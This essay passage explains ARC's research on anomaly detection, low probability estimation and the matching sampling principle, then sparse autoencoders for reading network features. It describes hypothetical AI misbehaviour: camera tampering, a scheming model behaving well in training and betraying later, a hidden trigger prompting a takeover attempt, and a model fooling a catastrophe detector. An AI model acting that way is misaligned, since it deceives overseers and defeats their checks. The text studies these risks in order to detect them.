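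If the conjecture is true, every surprising circuit of this kind has a short explanation that a computer can check. That wouldn't give anyone a way to find the explanation, and ARC concedes that the explanation might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture also covers only one property of one kind of circuit. ARC cares about it because trained networks are also surprising, in that they make far fewer errors than random ones. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith in explaining networks and change direction.

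### The cost of finding an explanation

According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, finding explanations is the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. The plan assumes that finding a model's explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model, so a developer could train the model and search for its explanation at the same time.

In the Game of Life, an explanation can be larger than the model it explains, which makes it harder to be sure that the explanation can be found. The rules fit in perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of some regularity might be a particular pattern of 250 cells. The Center's answer uses gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally across the grid and so make distant cells light up a fixed time apart. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only if the grid is large enough for them to keep appearing by chance,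 so a random search that uses as much computation as the grid would come across them too. The Center had neither a strong argument that such a search always finds the explanation nor a compelling counterexample.

The plan also assumes that harmful actions work by a different mechanism from good ones, and that an efficient test can tell the mechanisms apart. If this is false, eliciting knowledge is hopeless too, because the model would, in a sense, contain no knowledge of its tampering, and no reporter could learn the difference even from perfect labels.

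Prime numbers give some reason to hope that efficient tests can distinguish different mechanisms that produce the same result. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every whole number x. A few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), also pass this test, but for a different reason, and other efficient tests can distinguish them from primes. In the discussion under the 2022 post, the Center said that there was an efficient test like this for every clear case of two mechanisms that it knew of, and asked readers for exceptions.

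A more recent overview by one of ARC's researchers adds that the Center needs access to a network's training from the start. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Nobody could explain a finished network whose weights were scrambled this way, so the Center plans to watch the training and record structure as it forms.

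### Objections from inside the Center

David Matolcsi worked at the Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed that its plan would work. He worries mainly about how to explain facts that a model has learned from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains this further. But a method that allows unexplained facts could also allow "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and a deceptive model would pass.

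Asking for deeper explanations creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might look for Newton's theory, which could take far more computation than training the model did. Matolcsi thought the search should explain only what the model understands, but he didn't see how to define that.

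He doubted that any boundary used for anomaly detection would separate tampering from unfamiliar but honest behavior. In his example, robbers attack the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI defends it with its own swarm. The AI's defense is honest but unlike anything in the trusted cases. He also pointed out that a scheming model might behave well in training and betray people later for the same reason, to gain power. An explanation of its good behavior that included this motive would also explain the betrayal.

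The Center had another idea for telling tampering from honest defence. If someone removes half the steps of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another doesn't. Removing half the steps of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi found a case where this fails. If thieves attack the cameras and the AI honestly protects them all, removing half of its actions leaves some cameras unprotected, so the cameras disagree and the method wrongly flags the AI for tampering.

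He put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and said people at the Center usually put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

A staff member who had returned to the Center answered in 2026 that the plan had changed. The Center now aims to explain everything a network computes and to accept without explanation only facts about the data. For example, an explanation should show why a chess network is less likely to win after losing its queen, instead of treating the queen's value as a fact learned from games. The method would prefer the simplest facts that account for the data. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't be accepted as a basic fact. The staff member acknowledged that this makes the plan much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

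Another colleague agreed that false alarms and learned facts were among the most serious objections, and later accepted that no realistic application could avoid the question of learned facts. They valued the research less for the full plan than for the chance that it would produce a theory of explanation that works on neural networks at all. This is a reasonable defence, but it gives up much of the original reason to expect the method to scale.

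### Tests on models with planted errors

Researchers can test simpler forms of anomaly detection without a theory of explanation. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the models accepted sums as correct in "Bob" prompts when the first digit was one too high.

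The researchers first trained probes, which are linear classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations at one layer. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The best kind of probe, trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75 per cent. So the models usually still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. However, probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. A probe could therefore resemble either of the two reporters, and the researchers could tell which because they knew the right answers.

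The anomaly detection method used the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions to measure how those scores normally vary together. A new case counted as more anomalous the further its scores were from this pattern. With the best probes, the method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

On three of the datasets, the models answered much the same way for Bob as for Alice, and most detectors still scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of their success may therefore come from detecting the name rather than the wrong answers.

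An AUROC of 0.95 is also less impressive when bad answers are rare. If the scores of good and bad answers follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with this AUROC flags about 15 per cent of good answers when it catches 90 per cent of bad ones. If one answer in a thousand is bad, only about one in 165 flagged answers is bad.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried a much wider range of detectors than the earlier study, which Belrose had also worked on at the research group EleutherAI. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low but probably needs better detectors and better tests when they are high. These detectors compare statistics without explaining anything, so the results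 neither refute the Center's plan nor give it much support.

The Center has no working detector of its own. According to the recent overview by one of ARC's researchers, nobody has yet stated the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The Center has mostly set the method aside while it works on explaining why trained models make so few errors.

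## Why does the Alignment Research Center now test explanations against random sampling?

An explanation of why a trained network makes few errors is useful for safety if it helps predict rare, disastrous errors. Random testing can't do this well. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a million random tests have only a 63 per cent chance of catching it. Ten thousand tests without a failure can't show whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion. Over a billion uses, the first rate would mean about 10,000 catastrophes, while the second would almost certainly mean none.

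ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple plan for preventing such failures. Developers build a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates whether each output is catastrophic. They then search for kinds of input on which the model often sets off the detector, and train the model to set it off less. The plan has two main problems. A model smarter than the detector may learn to fool it. Even with a perfect detector, developers need to know how often the model fails on each kind of input, which takes far too many tests when failures are rare. ARC's recent work is mostly about the second problem, known as low probability estimation.

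### Rare words from small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the Center's tests of several methods for estimating such probabilities. Wu and Hilton gave language models with one, two and four layers strings of random tokens of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular next token. They picked tokens that came up between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true rates. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

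Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common in the sample and then corrects for this by weighting. An input that triggers the event and is sampled a thousand times more often than normal counts for a thousandth as much. One method adjusts the probability of each token in the input separately. The other changes the input one token at a time, favoring inputs that bring the model closer to producing the target word.

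The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations or scores on ordinary inputs, without searching for a triggering input. The simpler one measures how far the target word's score falls short of the winning score and fits a normal curve to the gap. The second applies the presumption of independence from the Center's work on heuristic arguments. It splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

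Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives each method's average score after a correction fitted to its results.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
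| Normal curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombining two parts of the activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, wandering search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every size, ahead of the recombining method, which was closest to the Center's ideas. Giving the recombining method many more runs didn't close the gap, which showed that its independence assumption was wrong. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the method's preparatory step removes correlations between the two parts but can leave other kinds of dependence, which mostly makes it overestimate rare events. But for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and estimates zero.

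Wu and Hilton remained interested in the losing approach because of that weakness. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate at one in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the codes as random. A model might similarly misbehave only on inputs that no search will find. Their experiments didn't test such cases and covered only single words and inputs made of independent tokens.

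### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center adopted a more general target, its matching sampling principle. The principle holds that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything about the network that random sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computation.

Sampling runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator with an expected squared error no larger than this, which takes time proportional to N runs of the network. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of the network's structure, which can be at most proportional in length to the weights. People don't have to understand the explanation, because an algorithm reads it.

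For example, suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and the explanation shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10¹⁸. An estimator that uses this independence needs about three million runs to measure the three rates, while plain sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe.

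The Center aims only to match sampling because some networks have little structure to use. If a network's outputs are effectively random across a thousand cases, the best anyone can do is check as many cases as possible, and sampling does nearly that. But the Center expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained ones, which have a lot of structure. This is a hope and doesn't follow from the principle.

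The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The Center now fixes the explanation first, then has the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network. An explanation that describes the network's structure should help with most such questions, whereas a list of all the answers would be too long.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, since otherwise plain sampling would satisfy the principle. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally it means never assuming that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those hundred inputs as ones and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the others. It doesn't generalize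 from the tests, however unreasonable that seems, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that its testers try. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should change its estimate for the other inputs only once it has that explanation.

A second version of the principle also requires that an algorithm can find the explanation. As in the Center's earlier plan, the algorithm would build the explanation while the network trains, which at worst would roughly double the computation needed for training.

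### Passing averages through a small network

The main method so far starts from what is known about the inputs and calculates the averages and variances of the activations layer by layer. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. One hidden unit computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and another computes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂. Each then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output unit subtracts the second unit's value from the first's and applies ReLU to the result. We want to find its average output.

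1. Each hidden unit's sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.
2. Replacing negative values with zero gives each unit a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
3. The difference between the two units has mean 0. If they were independent, its variance would be 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
4. If the difference followed a normal curve, replacing its negative values with zero would give an average of 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.33.

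The true average is 0.056. The third step is wrong because the two units use the same inputs and nearly always rise and fall together. Their covariance, which measures this shared movement, is 0.322. Including it cuts the variance of the difference to 0.682 − 2 × 0.322 = 0.038 and the estimate to 0.077. The estimate is still too high because the difference doesn't follow a normal curve.

Cumulant propagation extends this calculation. Cumulants are statistics that include means, variances and covariances, followed by higher-order terms that measure more complicated departures from a normal curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation but usually improves the estimate. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its sum is close to normal, and the covariance between two units is usually small. Ignoring the higher cumulants therefore causes much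 less error than in the two-unit example.

### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that this method beats sampling for one class of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. (This Wu is not the first author of the 2024 paper.) For random weights, normally distributed inputs and a fixed number of layers, their algorithm reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU and holds on average over the random weights.

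The ReLU results come from experiments on networks with 256 units per layer. For the same amount of arithmetic, the best versions of the algorithm had around 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and roughly 10 to 100 times lower on networks with four.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on rare events by having it estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30 per cent. It beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

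The algorithm falls behind in several places:

- **Depth.** Its error grows with the number of layers, while sampling's doesn't. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.
- **Width.** It does badly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.
- **Running time.** Its advantage shrinks when the researchers measure time on a real computer instead of counting arithmetic operations, which they blame mainly on unoptimised code.
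- **Training.** When they used the estimates to train a small network to copy a larger random one, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors cancel out over many steps, whereas the algorithm's errors may keep pointing the same way.

Comparing explanations with random sampling gives the Center a measurable way for an explanation to fail, which its earlier work on explanations lacked. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by removing from their algorithm two refinements that dealt with statistics in which the same unit appears more than once, such as a unit's variance. The simplified version's error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and it could no longer compete with sampling, although it might otherwise have looked like a reasonable approximation.

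### From random networks to trained ones

Training selects weights for what they do, so a trained network's weights are no longer random. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because the higher cumulants are small, but training could produce weights that make the higher cumulants the largest. Reward models have a similar problem, since they can be accurate on ordinary replies and wrong on the ones that optimisation selects. In 2025 ARC reported substantial but unfinished progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training had changed only the final weights. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this for later work.

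The comparison also assumes that researchers can describe the inputs mathematically, as they can with normal curves but not with real prompts. Matolcsi, who had also criticised the Center's plan for anomaly detection, argued in *Low Probability Estimation* that this makes many real probabilities impossible to estimate. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and that each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would coincide in about eight of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, which could change the answer enormously. This correlation may not be detectable from the network, because it is a fact about the people who write the prompts.

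The Center's usual answer is that the estimate only needs to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi thought this was reasonable, but that it made the method much less useful for predicting ordinary misbehavior, since a model probably doesn't know how often something will trigger that misbehavior. He also said that after a year at the Center he still couldn't explain what the phrase "what the model knows" meant. If it means a scheming model's own estimate of when it will get a chance to strike, then extracting that estimate is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

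Developers could instead use the estimate only as a training target, lowering it while an attacker searches for descriptions of inputs that raise it. Matolcsi thought this more promising, but expected realistic descriptions to be very hard to write. Training against the estimate also rewards the model for exploiting errors in it, so the estimate would have to stay reliable during that training.

Such a search could miss some triggers. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the debate example, and then attempt a takeover. Nobody can write those factors into a test today, and a random mixture of inputs would almost never contain them. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would then be too small to affect training. The Center accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method for such cases, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

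His biggest worry was that low probability estimation might not work at all. When he wrote, the main experimental evidence was the 2024 study, in which the Center's kind of method had done worse than importance sampling. The 2026 results weaken this objection because a method without samples beat sampling on rare events, though only in random networks with simple inputs. They don't bring the Center much closer to answering his example of a useful question, which was how likely ChatGPT is, given ten random dictionary words as a prompt, to write at least a hundred words that end in a threat to kill the user.

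### The Center's current plan

The 2026 overview by one of ARC's researchers, who says he doesn't speak for the whole organisation, describes how the plan should work. An estimator would use the structure that ARC records during training as advice when calculating how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. The plan's five parts are at very different stages.

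| Part of the plan | Where it stands in the overview |
|---|---|
| Estimators that don't rely on sampling | Strong results for random MLPs, with other designs still to do |
| Finding structure during training and turning it into advice | Many half-formed ideas, and no non-trivial example that the Center fully understands |
| Handling real inputs | Little concrete work so far, but now a set of bounded technical questions |
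| A mathematical definition of the behavior to aim for | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Optional, and mostly on hold |

For real inputs, the researcher proposes learning the pattern of the inputs from samples, then calculating how the model behaves on that pattern. He accepts sampling the inputs because, unless somebody has tampered with them, they haven't been optimised to look good to people, as training has optimised the model's weights to do, possibly to the point of fooling them. This would let the Center use ordinary statistics about users without trusting the model's behavior on a sample.

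Treating anomaly detection as optional leaves a gap, because in 2025 the Center relied on it to handle a model that fools the catastrophe detector. The overview describes a partial substitute. If the advice contains everything the model learned in training, a harmful plan based on a fact that people don't know should still raise the estimate. For instance, a model might have learned that a new refrigerant would damage the ozone layer, and the advice would give the estimator the same information.

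This substitute depends on finding structure during training, the part of the plan that has made the least progress for the time spent on it. The researcher suggests that good advice might be short programs that could have produced the network. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so in principle the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed describe it completely. Running that description would mean repeating the whole training, so useful advice would also need longer programs that run faster. He says that the Center needs to solve some small examples of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

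## What do sparse autoencoders claim to find inside a network?

The Alignment Research Center wants network explanations that an algorithm can read. Sparse autoencoders are a more direct attempt to explain networks to people, using a large learned dictionary.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that single neurons have no consistent relationship to what a network does, even though researchers can silence any neuron or force it on and test the result on any input. In one small language model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In an older vision model, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

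One proposed cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) put it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activations. A feature is something the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. Its direction is a pattern spread over many activations. Suppose a network tracks three features with only two activations:

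| Feature | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequence | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first activation alone can't distinguish DNA from recipes, because it is −0.5 for both, but the two activations together can. This works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If all three are present, their patterns cancel to zero, which is the same result as when none are present. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, which leaves room for a great many directions that barely interfere.

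Researchers at Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. In its example, there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the network predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right word, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the network always guesses between two words, and its error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to separate the features after training.

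### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers, trained on the activations of the network under study. The encoder takes a list of activations x and calculates a strength fᵢ for each dictionary entry, or latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

- encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)
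- decoder: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, and bᵢ and b are constants. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimises the average of this loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes the latents in use. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

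Suppose a dictionary has three latents whose directions are the rows of the table, each wᵢ equals dᵢ, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. A French text with a little interference might produce the activations (1.1, 0.1). The encoder calculates 1.1, −0.46 and −0.64, and ReLU turns these into 1.1, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (1.1, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.1² = 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, so the loss is 0.12. Somebody who read many texts that activate the first latent could label it "French". In a real case, training has to find the directions because nobody knows them beforehand.

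### Why a bigger dictionary looked like enough

A sparse autoencoder trains on a network's activations, which the network can produce in any quantity. It doesn't need the human judgements that reward models require, or the labelled answers that the reporter in the SmartVault example requires. People only have to interpret the latents afterwards, and language models can help with that. So the dictionary could in principle contain things its makers had never thought of.

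The method also makes use of more computing power. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They preferred autoencoders to stronger techniques partly because autoencoders can handle that much data, and partly because they worried that a stronger technique might recover features the network itself can't use.

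Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They wrote that the major concern had been that the method might not scale to models of this size and would be "unable to practically contribute to AI safety". The loss fell roughly as a power of the computation used. Some latents were related to deception, power-seeking and security holes in code, and forcing these on or off changed what the model wrote. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

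The larger hope was for a complete list of a network's features. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" the possible internal states of a network without splitting them into parts. Once they had the parts, people could monitor a network for a particular feature. Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the paper, also titled *Towards Monosemanticity*, described "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". If the list were complete, overseers could search it for features such as deceit or tampering and watch whether any became active, without having to be as capable as the AI. Neither paper claimed to have such a list.

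### What the hope of a complete list requires

For a sparse autoencoder to find a network's features, there has to be a definite list of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary could be unlimited in size. If so, a smaller dictionary would be a coarser summary of the same features, and choosing the right size would matter less than it seemed.

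A low training loss also has to indicate that the autoencoder has found the list. Bricken and colleagues looked for one reliable measure of success and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied partly on reading the latents themselves. Templeton and colleagues used the loss to choose the dictionary's size and the length of training, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. They called it an imperfect measure and had little confidence that it was the best one. Anthropic's researchers stated both conditions openly and went on to build larger dictionaries.

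The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with little total activation. It doesn't measure whether a latent matches a feature that the network uses.

### Splitting, and what the dictionaries leave out

Feature splitting is when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three, mostly covering letters, digits and strings that encode ordinary text respectively, and the next size up had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

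Splitting fits the conjecture if it eventually stops, but the latents in these examples were still splitting at the largest dictionary sizes tried. Bricken and colleagues also noticed that latents sometimes merge as the dictionary grows, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply coarse and fine summaries.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Only about 12 million of that dictionary's 34 million latents were live, meaning that they activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept usually had its own latent if its frequency in the training text was above a threshold, which was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents. A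 search of the dictionary for dangerous concepts is therefore least likely to find the rarest ones.

A dictionary can hold information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City, but a person reading the list of latents would have to think of combining them.

The dictionary reconstructs only part of the activations. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations in the one-layer model with their main dictionary's reconstruction, they kept 79 per cent of the layer's contribution to predicting text. Their largest dictionary kept 94.5 per cent, but they warned that each further gain probably needs more latents than the one before.

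The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, also show diminishing returns. Going from 768 latents to 98,304 cut the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14, but the last doubling cut it by only 6 per cent.

### How a worse list can have a lower loss

Suppose a network tracks the nationality and profession of the person a text is about. It has 13 features, five nationalities and eight professions, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. For a text about a Polish chemist, a dictionary of 13 latents uses "Polish" and "chemist" at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of 40 latents, one for each combination, uses a single "Polish chemist" latent at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the dictionary of 40 has the lower loss even though the network has only 13 features.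 A larger dictionary has room for more of these combinations.

Using fewer active latents can also make a latent miss cases that its label covers. If every text about spaniels is also about dogs, a "spaniel" latent can include the direction for "dog", and the "dog" latent may then not activate on those texts. This is called feature absorption, and Chanin and colleagues studied it, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026). A detector based on the "dog" latent would miss the texts about spaniels, and a "deception" latent could miss a common kind of deception in the same way.

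In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already found such a gap in a latent that responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the latent. In their random examples, the latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") five times, and another latent for Arabic script fired instead. The label "Arabic script" was a good description of when the latent fired, but a less good guide to when it would not fire.

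### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries add new information or only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures how well the result reconstructs the activations. They sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

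- A **novel latent** resembles nothing in the smaller dictionary (for GPT-2, no similarity above 0.7). Adding it usually improves the reconstruction.
- A **reconstruction latent** closely resembles at least one latent in the smaller dictionary. Adding it usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information then counts twice, so they swapped it for its counterparts.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10 per cent. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues could turn each dictionary into the next larger one, from 768 latents up to 12,288, by adding the latents that had no close match and swapping the others. The error fell on average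 at each step. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete as well as coarse.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as a latent for "Polish chemist" would resemble those for "Polish" and "chemist". To break down such latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

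They then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. These parts, called meta-latents, also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size.

This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic. It doesn't show what the atoms are, because the meta-SAE is another sparse autoencoder and can combine features for the same reasons. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. Leask and colleagues say that their methods identify neither the canonical units nor the right dictionary size, and that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

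The evidence is less clear on whether sparse autoencoders find a unique set of latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a close match. But Zhang and Wang cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point shared just 30 per cent of their latents. The results may differ because the studies used different networks, dictionary sizes or ways of matching latents. Dictionaries of different sizes do differ, and the method doesn't identify one size as correct.

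### The latents that matter most

Zhang and Wang, writing in October 2026, argue that researchers had been collecting quality metrics for dictionaries without first saying what a dictionary is for. They propose that it should form a basis of atomic interpretable units, with latents and concepts matched one-to-one. No latent should duplicate another, mix concepts or go unused, and no concept should be missing. They add that only a few latents should be active on any input, because people can't follow an explanation with a thousand terms.

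This goal is clearer, but someone has to decide which concepts count and how finely to divide them. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that nobody can observe the full set of concepts in a real language model, so they rely on indirect measures.

The usual tests of whether a latent has a single meaning can be too easy. A language model reads examples that activate the latent and writes a description, and a judge uses the description to predict when the latent will fire on new text. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing neither. In that case, a description that mentions only Socrates looks perfect, because the judge correctly predicts that the latent won't fire on any token in the sample.

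Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three passages that activate the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and ask it to rank them. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. They also group latents by dominance, the average share of total activation that a latent supplies. In dictionaries of thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input.

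They evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders. For the most dominant quarter of latents, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8 per cent of the time, against 64.1 per cent for the others. The gap is small, and two of the seven autoencoder designs didn't show it, possibly because of their settings. Still, the latents an explanation relies on most are, if anything, slightly harder to describe. The gap also appeared in larger models, up to Qwen3-32B, though most of the work used models with no more than 2.7 billion parameters.

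The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose decoder directions had a similarity above 0.7 with their own. In the typical dictionary, a latent in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Near-duplicates can fire in different contexts and still write nearly the same thing into the network, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding.

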